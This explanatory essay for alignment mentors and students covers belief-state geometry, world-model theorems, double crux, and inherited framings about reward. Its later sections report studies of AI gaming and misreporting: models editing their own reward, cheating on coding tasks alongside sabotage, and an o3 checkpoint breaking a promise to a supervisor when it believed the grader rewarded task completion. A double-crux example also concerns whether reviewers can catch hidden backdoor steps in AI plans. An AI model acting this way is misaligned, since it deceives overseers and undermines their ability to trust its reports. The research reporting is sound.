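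The fractal in Mess3 is not conclusive evidence that the network represents belief states. A simple formula converts the probabilities of the next letter into the belief state and back, so a network that represented only those probabilities would show the same fractal. Better evidence comes from a second process, which outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues measured how far apart the network placed each pair of belief states. The true distances between belief states accounted for 95 per cent of the variation, while differences in the next-bit predictions accounted for only 31 per cent.

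They found this second geometry only by combining the activations of all the layers. The theory can explain that, since distinctions that don't affect the next bit are no longer useful at the last layer. But Shai told AXRP that they had not been looking for it and saw the explanation in hindsight. The theory also doesn't imply that a linear formula should work, and neither of them had a good explanation of why it did. In a later review of the blog post *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai regretted leaving the second process out.

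### What happened next

Mateusz Piotrowski, a MATS participant, led the experiments for a follow-up, *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025). Shai mentored him, Riechers developed the mathematics with both of them, and Daniel Filan managed the project, so the division of labour was close to Wentworth's. The team looked inside a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3, just after the attention step that gathers information from earlier letters, and found a different fractal from the one the original theory describes.

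They explained the difference by what attention can compute. A perfect reader updates her belief one letter at a time, and each update depends on the one before. Attention reads all the earlier letters at once and adds up their separate contributions. The amended theory therefore starts from the initial belief and adds one correction for each letter. Each correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x for every step back, where x is the chance of moving to each of the other states. If x is 0.15, the factor is 0.55, and a letter three places back has a weight of about 0.17.

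They had already seen the network's attention fade in this way, so the match proves little. But the amended theory also made a new prediction, which turned out to be correct. When x is more than a third, the factor is negative, so the corrections must alternate between positive and negative. Attention weights can't be negative, so a network with one attention head should do badly on such a process, and one with two heads should manage by using one for each sign.

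Simplex (2025), the research organisation that Shai and Riechers founded, reported extending the theory to processes whose belief states fill shapes other than a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalents. By 2026, the main question was whether any of this holds outside toy networks. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that the artificial process determines the whole language in the original experiment, so success there doesn't show that transformers do the same with English. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a triangle can also appear in a large model when several internal features merely cover different ranges of one variable.

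The strongest evidence so far comes from *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, some of whom worked through MATS or a similar programme, gave six openly available language models long strings of letters generated by 40 artificial processes, most of them newly designed. The models received no further training. A linear formula recovered the belief states from the models' activations with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. For most processes, the activations also contained more information about the belief states than next-letter probabilities could explain, and the surplus was larger where the theory predicted it would be. When the researchers replaced one represented belief with another, the models' predictions changed to match the new belief.

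Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could already predict well, and they acknowledge that a model might represent something else from which one can calculate the beliefs. The models' predictions were also less impressive than their activations. For a typical process, the main model they tested predicted about as well as a rule that looks only at the last four letters or so.

### A theorem about agents

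*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can reliably achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, one can work out from its choices how its environment behaves. This result sounds similar to the previous one but is much harder to test on a trained system.

Suppose a robot's valve opens 70 per cent of the time when the robot turns it. The robot is asked to choose between two goals for its next ten attempts, either at most six openings or more than six. A competent robot chooses more than six, which has a 65 per cent chance. If the dividing line is seven, it chooses at most seven, which has a 62 per cent chance. An observer can infer from where the robot switches that the probability is about 0.7, without looking inside the robot.

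In the general theorem, P is the true probability that an action leads to a given result, and n is the largest number of sub-goals in a row that the agent can handle. The agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the valve and a robot with δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.22 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities if the agent cares only about the immediate result of an action.

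This theorem is about what one can work out from an agent's behaviour, so a student who looks inside a robot's network and finds no map of its surroundings has not refuted it. The theorem doesn't establish where the information is, or whether the agent uses it to plan. It also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of a finite world with fixed rules, and that the agent never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions and finds that one can still recover a model, though a less accurate one, from an agent that acts at random.

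The most useful prediction is that the average error falls as agents learn to handle longer goals. In a simulated world with 20 states and five actions, the agents that Richens and colleagues trained failed completely at some goals, so δ is 1 in the worst case and the formula puts no limit on the error. Even so, the average error fell as predicted, at about the rate the theorem gives for better agents. The error might not have fallen, so this result is some reason to expect the method to work on agents that don't meet the assumptions.

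### Should every theory have to do this?

The requirement is good at exposing theories with little content. Richens and colleagues point out that the good regulator theorem, an influential result from 1970, shows only that a controller doesn't act at random, and only under strong assumptions. The theorem is supposed to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system, but a controller that does the same thing in every situation could count as a model. A student who asked what to look for in a trained network would discover this within an hour. The requirement also gives students the feedback that conceptual work lacks, and this feedback doesn't depend on a mentor's opinion, as when Piotrowski got the fractal wrong.

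The case against deriving such predictions is that many alignment theories are about systems that don't exist yet. The power-seeking theorems, for example, concern optimal policies, so a survey of how today's chatbots respond to shutdown would provide little evidence for or against them. A student who has ten weeks and must test something will be drawn to claims that experiments on a four-layer transformer can settle. A student who starts with Soares's sharp left turn could easily end up working on a tidier and less important problem.

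A failed test can also be misleading. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the two-random-bits process perfectly, even though a linear formula can't recover the belief states from it. If training had produced that network, their regression would have failed even though the theory's main claim was true. For ordinary text, the full geometry would need far more dimensions than any current model has, so a model must compress it, and in 2024 the theory did not explain how. Shai calls the whole programme a bet that might not be useful at scale.

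A mentor can prepare for this by having the student write down, before the test, everything the prediction needs besides the theory's central claim. For the fractal, the central claim is that a good predictor must distinguish any two pasts that lead to different futures. The prediction also needed the following.

| Extra assumption | How to check it separately |
|---|---|
| The network predicts almost as well as possible | Compare its error with the lowest possible error, which one can calculate for an artificial process |
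| A linear formula can read the belief states | Try a more flexible formula, and see whether it also "succeeds" on shuffled data |
| The belief states are in the layer examined | Repeat the test on all the layers together |
| The method would find them if they were there | Try it on a network built by hand to contain them |

If the fractal is missing and every extra assumption passes its check, the theory is in doubt. If an assumption fails, the student can repair the theory and run the test again, but the mentor should ask what the repaired theory predicts that she hasn't already seen. Piotrowski and colleagues could answer with the second attention head. A student has no answer if she says only that the belief states must be there in a form nobody has thought of, and after two or three repairs like that she should probably give up the theory.

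When a theory concerns future systems, the mentor can ask which property of those systems matters and whether a toy system can have it. A student who can't build a superhuman planner can still compute the optimal policy in a world with 20 states. If no toy system can have the property, the theory may predict a trend, such as belief states becoming clearer as predictions improve. If a theory offers neither a toy system nor a trend, the student can still work on it using only proofs and counterexamples as checks, as long as she writes "untested" at the top and doesn't replace the theory with a claim about chatbots just to have something to measure.

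## Written dialogues and double crux

When a mentor and a student disagree about a theory that nobody can test yet, they can use double crux, a procedure for finding out what their disagreement depends on. A crux is a belief that supports a conclusion strongly enough that someone who gave up the belief would probably give up the conclusion too. A double crux is a statement that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, described double crux in 2016 as one of its newer concepts.

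Sabien, in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, gives five steps.

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, as when one person thinks a claim 60 per cent likely and the other 90.
2. Make it specific. Define the terms, choose a test case and, where possible, argue about what to do instead of what is true.
3. Look for cruxes, alone or together, and see whether any belong to both people.
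4. Imagine learning the answer, and check for any reluctance to change one's mind.
5. Repeat, because a double crux often depends on another one.

The two people have succeeded when they accept the same if-then statements. They might agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and shouldn't otherwise, but still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying.

### A plan for people to carry out

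Suppose a student wants to spend her ten weeks designing an AI system that only writes plans, which people then check and carry out. She thinks this would be much safer than a system that acts on its own, but her mentor thinks it would make little difference. They agree to debate whether she should do the project, using a plan for reorganising a city's power grid as their example. Each then spends ten minutes alone writing down cruxes.

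Both lists mention whether companies would be willing to use a system that only plans. She wrote that they would, and he wrote that they wouldn't, because letting the system act is quicker. They disagree about this and both think it matters, but it isn't a double crux, because they could spend the whole hour on it without changing his mind. When he imagines every company promising to use only planners and keeping the promise, he finds that he would still advise against the project, because a harmful plan does harm whoever carries it out.

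She asks what would change his mind. He says he would support the project if people could reliably find a harmful step in a plan too complicated for them to have written. She would drop the project if they couldn't, because her whole case depends on people being able to check such plans. This is a double crux, and they can design a test for it. A language model could write 40 plans for reorganising a small computer network, 20 of which include a hidden step that lets an outsider in. Reviewers would get an hour for each plan. The test would also have to count false alarms, since a reviewer could catch all 20 by rejecting every plan. She expects the reviewers to catch at least 18 of the 20, and he expects fewer than 10.

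Before they run it, he imagines that the reviewers catch 18 and notices that he isn't convinced, because the planner he worries about would be much better at hiding things than this model. So they try again, and settle on how the reviewers' success changes as the planner improves. If the reviewers catch 18 of a weak model's hidden steps and 17 of a strong model's, he will support the project. If they catch only 8 of the strong model's, she will choose another. They have stopped arguing about companies, though they would still have to argue about whether the trend continues for planners more capable than any they can test.

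A facilitator could have got them there sooner. Eli Tyre, who coined the word "distillitator", originally had double-crux facilitation in mind, according to *MATS Models*. When two people argue, the facilitator has to keep track of what each one means. Here, the facilitator would have asked the mentor whether the companies' promise would change his mind without giving an opinion on whether it should, as in idea extraction.

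### The 2021 conversations

In late 2021 MIRI published, with very little editing, a series of written conversations about how hard alignment is and how AI will develop. Ngo and Yudkowsky began the series with a text chat that Soares moderated, and Christiano, Shah, Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and others joined later. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff speeds, meaning how abruptly AI systems will become far more capable. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a reader's notes on the series, describes one of the conversations as jumping between many topics, some about AI and some about how people ought to reason.

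When Ngo and Yudkowsky talked on 14 September, Yudkowsky's pessimism relied heavily on what he calls consequentialism, reasoning that searches for a path to a chosen outcome. Ngo agreed that a large amount of it would be dangerous, but doubted that this one abstraction was enough to predict how AI would develop before reaching that point.

Ngo began with Yudkowsky's extensive earlier writing on AI systems that improve their own design. Deep learning had since produced powerful systems without such self-improvement, and Ngo concluded that powerful abstractions become messier when applied to the real world. Yudkowsky replied that he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. He compared this to a company that can't hire enough programmers to build its app, which doesn't refute what anyone said about the difficulty of serving a million users. Ngo answered that the argument had needed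 the unstated premise that nothing else would make the abstraction much less relevant, and that the argument was wrong once this premise was included. Yudkowsky wrote "Sure" and added that people should learn to state such premises aloud.

Ngo found the weak premise, and Yudkowsky conceded it immediately, though he still thought the two kinds of mistake teach different lessons.

Ngo then asked what a person's utility function assigns values to. Yudkowsky answered that to grasp his concept of utility, Ngo would have to do homework exercises that "I don't know how to prescribe". One possible exercise was to take a few dozen agents whose choices supposedly can't fit the theory of expected utility, and work out how to get money out of each. For example, someone who will pay a penny each time to swap tea for coffee, coffee for cocoa and cocoa for tea ends up with the tea she started with and three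 pennies less.

Ngo raised a harder case, an agent that refuses money out of honour. Yudkowsky said that either you can see honour as a way of reaching some destination, or optimisation for other outcomes would not have produced it. Ngo objected that people don't see their instinct against killing as a way of reaching a destination, even though evolution produced it. After twelve minutes they discovered that Ngo had taken "you" to mean the honourable agent, while Yudkowsky had meant someone observing the agent.

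The talk stalled soon afterwards. Yudkowsky wrote that most people he argues with have never worked with a deep generalisation that covers unobvious cases, so trying to convey the source of his knowledge "feels doomed". Soares suggested a crux, whether there will be a long period in which people can learn how to align dangerous AI systems from ones that are not yet dangerous. Yudkowsky worried that the conversation had become too general, and wanted specific ideas to refute. Ngo said he had some, but he had already proposed moving on to geopolitics, and the next messages were about how governments would react to AI.

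Ngo also kept asking for predictions. In another conversation, he and Yudkowsky discussed whether Yudkowsky had made any advance predictions between 2008 and 2015. They returned to the subject in a later exchange, which is included in the log of the final discussion, between Shah and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was applying the wrong standard. Newton's theory of gravity predicted Neptune, he argued, but nobody expects probability theory to predict a planet, and the proper question is how closely a real system fits the abstraction. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was well defined. He had no way to check Yudkowsky's claims about what followed from consequentialism, and a striking prediction would help him tell a precise concept from an evocative metaphor.

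Yudkowsky is right that people don't judge arithmetic by its predictions, but anyone can learn arithmetic from a book and check each step, and Ngo could not do that with consequentialism. Many mentors will recognise Yudkowsky's position, because they too see that an idea fails before they can say why. A student can't tell that kind of judgement from a confident mistake. The mentor can at least set the homework, and the money exercise is a good choice because its answers are easy to check.

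### What writing adds

A written dialogue leaves a record of claims that people can check. Ngo took "miracle" to mean an event of negligible probability and couldn't remember Yudkowsky saying that people should prepare for one. He searched the transcript, found the sentence and realised that he had not read it as practical advice. When Shah sent both men a draft summary of their debate, Yudkowsky objected that one of Ngo's ideas, using limited AI systems to do better alignment research, was "just not plausible". Shah could quote the sentence in which Yudkowsky had called it one of the more plausible miracles. Ngo also corrected the draft, which attributed to him the claim that people wouldn't carry out plans that could destroy the world.

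A third party can also trace one idea through several people's arguments. Ngo had suggested the student's system, which states plans without executing them. In Shah and Yudkowsky's log, Shah argues in a draft that a harmful plan would have to be complicated enough to fool the people carrying it out, so having people execute the plans at least raises the level of intelligence at which the danger begins. Yudkowsky replies that a plan powerful enough to save the world is dangerous in human hands too, and that a system with weaker plans might as well be a rock. The student and her mentor could start from this disagreement. Shah also thought the debate had neglected a major crux, whether limited systems could do alignment research better than people.

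Yudkowsky gives a reason to insist on concrete cases. Someone may imagine a helpful AI system designing nanotechnology when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. A student can avoid switching examples like this by writing one down and answering both questions about it.

Dialogues of this length about alignment theory from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find.

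### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main study of whether such formats settle disputes. It describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to find out what would change their minds. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

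| Median | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

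(An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The work in the fourth row is cognitive.)

Even the small drop from 25 to 20 per cent had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the political response to AI, since GPT-4 had just come out and regulators were starting to react. Only one cited a better understanding of a debated question, which was how often other species died out after humans arrived.

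The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The two sides shared few of their best cruxes. The concerned group's were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

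They did find that they disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected a more general one. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned group was readier to believe such arguments. This is a problem for conceptual alignment research, because someone who distrusts such arguments in general won't be persuaded by another one.

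In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was not the main problem, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments well. One reader noticed, however, that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's argument that avoiding extinction would require many things to go right. Some participants also felt misunderstood, but after a median of 80 hours the sceptics had clearly engaged with the other side.

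The study had no comparison group, and the researchers picked people who disagreed strongly about events decades away. A mentor and a student arguing about reviewers and hidden steps have a better chance of agreeing.

Scientists who can run an experiment together do somewhat better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 scholars across 13 such projects. About 34 per cent said that beliefs had changed, 24 per cent that they hadn't, and the rest that it was complicated. None thought the results favoured their opponent. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Of the 29, 27 said they would do it again. These figures probably make the method look better than it is, since everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project.

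Studies of double crux itself are hard to find, and Sabien wrote that it "has yet to receive formal study". Some people suspect that habits such as paraphrasing and giving examples account for most of its benefit. *The Basic Double Crux pattern* partly agrees, but argues that following a chain of double cruxes, as the student and her mentor did, is also a very efficient way to work through a disagreement. Someone could test this by teaching some pairs only the habits and others the whole procedure.

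### Arguing with a mentor

A student can expect these formats to help them understand a debate, even if no participant changes their mind. *Why They Disagree* (2025) distinguishes an observer's understanding of a debate from reconciliation between its participants. It uses an algorithm to extract the main arguments about AI risk from podcast interviews and finds, like Rosenberg and colleagues, that the two sides differ more about causes and forecasts than about morals.

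A student's agreement with her mentor is hard to interpret. She may need his recommendation, and she knows he has thought about the subject for longer, so she may drop a belief because he dislikes it. Even published researchers feel this pressure. One of the scholars who replied to Isch and colleagues was more anxious at the start of a project because the co-author who proposed it was about ten times more accomplished. Yudkowsky told Ngo that his own main mistake in an old debate with the economist Robin Hanson was letting an audience that was nodding along to Hanson influence him. Ngo could also remain unconvinced by Yudkowsky for months with little consequence, which a student in a ten-week programme may not feel free to do.

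In the workshop script *Double Crux In A Box*, both people list their cruxes before comparing them. This order can help because the student commits to her own cruxes before she hears her mentor's view. The script also warns that people can't ask others to be open-minded unless they are open-minded themselves. The mentor should therefore list at least one crux that the student could check before the programme ends. If he can't think of one, she should treat his view as advice and stop trying to change his mind. The facilitator should be someone who won't be assessing her, since the mentor can't facilitate and argue at the same time.

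The mentor and mentee can then each summarise the other's position in writing and correct the summary of their own, as Ngo and Yudkowsky corrected Shah's draft. The mentor can judge the mentee on her summary, but shouldn't judge her on whether she agrees with him. A week later, she should write down her estimate again, with the reason for any change. If it has moved to his estimate and she can't say why, she has probably deferred to him.

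If both participants in a dialogue record dated predictions, they can later find out that they were both wrong. In a 2022 tournament that Rosenberg and colleagues mention, superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025, earlier than either group expected.

Students can also practise on one another, where status matters less. In one exercise from *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, students had to find a new disagreement with each partner, which is hard for beginners with few opinions about alignment. *Double Crux In A Box* makes disagreements easier to find by having a leader read out statements while everyone holds up zero to five fingers to show how strongly they agree. But two beginners may both know too little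 to settle their disagreement. A reader of Sabien's chapter described people who knew no medicine trying to settle whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. They searched their own beliefs for a crux when they should have consulted a textbook. A mentor who overhears a similar argument can stop it and tell the students what to read.

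## Inheriting a mentor's framings

A student who defers to her mentor in a written dialogue knows what they disagreed about, but she is less likely to notice an assumption they share, especially if she learned it from him. A framing is the set of concepts and assumptions people use to state a problem, and it determines what they count as a solution. Mentors pass on their framings as they teach, usually without meaning to.

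### How a student picks one up

Suppose it is 2021, and a mentor asks a student to find a reward that a very capable AI system could safely maximise. In reinforcement learning, developers let a system act, score its actions and adjust the system accordingly. They call the score the "reward". The project rests on an unstated assumption that a system trained this way will end up trying to get a high score.

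The word "reward" makes it easy to assume that a robot wants its reward, since people generally want rewards. The problem she is working on then gives her no reason to question this assumption. She proposes rewarding a robot for each piece of rubbish it puts in a bin, and her mentor replies that the robot will tip the bin out and start again. She proposes that a person press a button when the room looks clean, and he replies that the robot will seize the button. These are good objections if the robot wants its reward, and she soon learns to make them herself. If she asked why the robot would want anyone to press the button, he would probably explain how reinforcement learning works, because he would think she hadn't understood the basics.

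He also judges her work. He is pleased when she finds a new way for the robot to cheat, and she wants to please him again. This can affect her research even if she never flatters him or hides a doubt, because she may spend her ten weeks on whatever goes well in meetings.

In *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Adam Shimi, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, wrote that nearly every attempt to produce new conceptual researchers relied on mentoring by existing ones. He said that newcomers therefore absorbed their mentors' "ontological commitments", meaning ideas about what kinds of thing the problem involves, and then found it hard to explore a very different approach.

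Experiments sometimes expose a bad assumption by giving a surprising result, but the student has only arguments to work with. Even an experiment might not help her. A robot whose goal is to get rubbish into the bin behaves the same as one whose goal is the reward for putting it there, as long as nothing else earns the reward. Somebody has to suspect the assumption before they can design a test that distinguishes the two robots.

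The substitutes for experiments have the same weakness. A valid proof about reward-maximising agents doesn't show that any will exist. A student who has played the breaker many times, always assuming that the system pursues exactly what the training rewards, may start to treat that worst case as normal. This was part of Turner's complaint to Demski about the game.

### Does a trained system want its reward?

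Turner wrote a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning and later admitted believing throughout that trained systems pursue reward. The standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". In 2022 Turner argued that this description is a poor guide to what a trained system will pursue.

Turner's argument starts from how reward changes a network. Each time the robot puts rubbish in the bin, someone presses the button, which makes the computations that have just run more likely to run again in similar situations. Those computations were probably something like "if there is rubbish in view, pick it up", so training strengthens habits concerned with rubbish. Suppose the robot later works out that the button changes it. If it pressed the button itself, it would become a robot that presses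 buttons, and less rubbish would reach the bin. A robot that cares about rubbish therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

The usual reply is that training selects systems that get a lot of reward, so it will produce systems that want reward. Turner answered that the same argument would imply that people mainly aim to pass on their genes, because evolution selected them for doing so, yet few people have that aim. If the robot earns its reward only by reaching a red object, training selects for reaching red objects exactly as strongly as for getting reward.

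Turner partly blamed the word "reward", and later published a longer warning about suggestive names. In it he used a test from Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about AI researchers who called part of a program "understand" and then assumed it understood something. McDermott advised calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood.

The student can try this on her mentor's claims. "The robot will seize the button because it maximises reward" becomes "the robot will seize the button because people used G0034 to adjust it", and the conclusion no longer follows. Turner's own theorem about keeping options open holds up better, because it stays true even if the rewards are only random numbers attached to outcomes. Read this way, though, the theorem no longer seems to be about something a machine wants. Turner lists "power-seeking" as a misleading term,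 along with "agent", "optimal" and even "training", but accepts that people need some of these words to communicate.

Turner also finds it strange when people say they are worried about "goal-directed optimizers", aren't sure what those are, and will therefore work on deconfusion. The student who was trying to define "goal" should take this seriously, because he had plenty of help with his definition but nobody asked whether the systems he cared about contain anything that the word describes.

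Experienced readers also felt social pressure over the question. One ranked Turner's essay on reward among the best posts of its year, then withdrew the review and later restored it. The reader explained that they had withdrawn it partly because they were conforming to people who disagreed with Turner on related topics.

### What the experiments suggest

Turner's criticism also rested on an unexamined assumption, that a robot starts out knowing nothing and so would already care about rubbish by the time it could think about reward. But a language model has been trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that crave it, before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. By 2025 Turner had given up that argument and thought reward-seeking was more likely than before, but still predicted that ordinary training would not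 produce a system that mainly wants reward for its own sake.

Experiments on "reward hacking" don't settle this, because the term covers both doing a task in an unintended way, as when a model writes the expected answers into its program, and pursuing the score itself, as when a model edits its own score. Models often do the first. When Carson Denison and colleagues led a model step by step towards the second in 2024, it edited its own reward in well under 1 per cent of trials. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also attempted sabotage. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* contrasts this with a 2026 reproduction in which openly available models cheated consistently but did not consistently show the wider misbehaviour.

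Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, came closer to a direct test. They asked whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it thinks its grader, the automated process that scores it, will reward. The two usually coincide, so the researchers separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader prefers one style of code and the company's leadership prefers another. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes in the style it thinks the grader likes, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise that as a test.

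They applied this to four stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Overall, later versions sided with the grader more. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish.

| What the documents said | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
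| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so its honesty in the second row seems to have depended on thinking that honesty would score well.

Højmark and colleagues point out that they studied one run of one family of models, mostly on short coding tasks. They also define reward-seeking more broadly than Turner does. They count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide what it does, even if it pleases the grader only to protect some other goal. To pass Turner's test, a system must reliably prefer reward without a finished task to a finished task without reward, and it must try to influence the reward signal itself. The model that broke its promise doesn't pass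 this test because it broke the promise to finish the task.

By 2026, a student could not safely inherit either framing whole. Students who had learned that trained systems seek reward by definition had no reason to expect the early and late versions to differ, and those who had learned from Turner that reward would be a secondary motive at most had no reason to expect the figures of 87 and 9 per cent.

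Once people recognized this as an assumption, they could ask when it holds. *Physics of RL* explores that question with a toy mathematical model. If a network trains on many kinds of task, a habit that suits one task grows stronger only on that task, while a habit of working out what earns reward can grow stronger on all of them. In the model, the rarer thoughts about reward are at the start, the more varied the training must be before they dominate. Turner had mentioned in 2022 that this could happen in a system that learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets.

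"Reward-seeker" may already be turning into another inherited framing. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people have defined the category too carelessly, and that anyone looking only for systems that care about reward will miss similar motives that are at least as plausible. Reading a model's reasoning may not help. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that piles up guesses about what people want it to think they want, until its reasoning "permits nearly any interpretation". A mentor who expects reward-seeking will find it in such a transcript, and will probably teach students to do the same.

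### Five researchers in three months

Shimi tried to avoid this with Refine, a three-month programme that Conjecture hosted from August to October 2022 and that was meant to produce researchers with their own, radically different agendas. He assigned no topics and acted as a "generalist mentor", someone who could see value and problems in almost any approach. The five participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how people come to know things about alignment. For the other ten weeks, they produced ideas, discussed them with Shimi and wrote them up. The discussions covered what each idea assumed as well as where it failed.

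In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi wrote that none of the five participants had met the programme's own standard. Two were pursuing their own research, but it was not radically different from existing approaches. A third was still working out a direction, the fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment.

He blamed a lack of effort directed at the goal. He had advertised on websites and chat groups where people interested in AI risk already gathered, so he had no chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. He thought he should have selected harder for people who could generate their own ideas and tolerate working alone. He also wished he had started with exercises, an overview of existing work and a determined effort to find flaws in it.

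The reading group and Shimi's own ideas probably mattered too. Before the programme began, the group covered essays by Critch, Wentworth, Hubinger, Christiano and Soares, so the participants met five established framings before they had written down any of their own. A good part of the discussion was about two of Shimi's ideas. A generalist mentor also has framings, and his students may find them harder to spot because they are about research in general.

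Someone who had talked to Shimi about Refine thought his count was too harsh. They expected even a perfectly run programme to produce a new direction only rarely, and to succeed more often by producing a variation on an existing one. Arithmetic supports the objection. If a good programme gave each participant a one in ten chance of developing a radically new agenda, five participants would still produce none 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The result does count against an unrealistic success rate of one in two, which would produce none only about 3 per cent of the time.

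All five said they would highly recommend Refine. Together they wrote about 25 posts. Several alignment researchers thought the five had come to understand the problem deeply, though some of them had already been working on it. When a reader asked how other programmes compared, Shimi didn't know of any statistics.

### Thirty people and some whiteboards

AFFINE, a month-long seminar that first ran in 2026, tried to reduce the mentor's role. Its organisers argue that in an unsettled field, the only way to produce presentable work quickly and predictably is to accept somebody's framing too early. Most programmes want results within months, so they push newcomers to adopt a framing too early. The organisers add that good mentors are scarce, and that having a mentor doesn't encourage people to pursue their own ideas.

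The thirty participants therefore did much of the teaching. An app let them mark the topics they were willing to explain and let others book a session. The organisers believe that explaining an idea forces people to rework how they think about it. Nineteen mentors, some only briefly involved, also gave talks and personal advice. One of them, Linda Linsefors, had taken part in Refine.

The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but the participants didn't believe it. They tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted and do that. Since there was no grade to win, this is good evidence of how strong the wish to please is. The organisers responded by saying plainly that they wanted ambitious theoretical work and nothing empirical. That may have calmed people down, but the organisers also passed on the framing that the answers would not come from experiments,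 which many alignment researchers reject.

Participants rated the AFFINE seminar 9.1 out of 10 for whether they would recommend it, 8.6 for its effect on their model of the alignment problem, and 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity. A month later, they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 other people from the seminar. The organisers are proud of these figures but warn against focusing too much on them.

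None of these ratings measures whether participants came away with more varied framings. Someone who had adopted a new framing wholesale would also report a large effect on their model of the problem. Thirty people who teach one another for a month could easily start to think more alike, especially since most of these participants had a background in science or engineering. The next seminar could check by having everyone write a page on what the alignment problem is, on arrival and again on leaving. Judges who don't know which set came first could then rate how much the pages in each set differ from one another.

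### Mentors and students in other sciences

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi, 2020) studied mentorship outside alignment, using records of nearly 40,000 scientists and almost 1.2 million papers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. It compared students whose mentors would later win a prize with students whose mentors had similar records but didn't win one. The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field. But the most successful students worked on their own topics rather than their mentors', and wrote no more than a small fraction of their papers with their mentors.

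In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (2018), Jean Liénard and colleagues studied 18,856 researchers who had trained under one mentor for a doctorate and another afterwards. Most worked in biomedical fields, especially neuroscience. Researchers were more likely to succeed in academia if their two mentors had different expertise and they used both kinds in their own work.

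Both studies were observational, so the students who departed from their mentors' topics may have succeeded because they were more able or more confident to begin with. Liénard and colleagues' data also leave out everyone who quit before a second period of training. Success meant a good career, and a field with a mistaken assumption can give good careers to people who share it.

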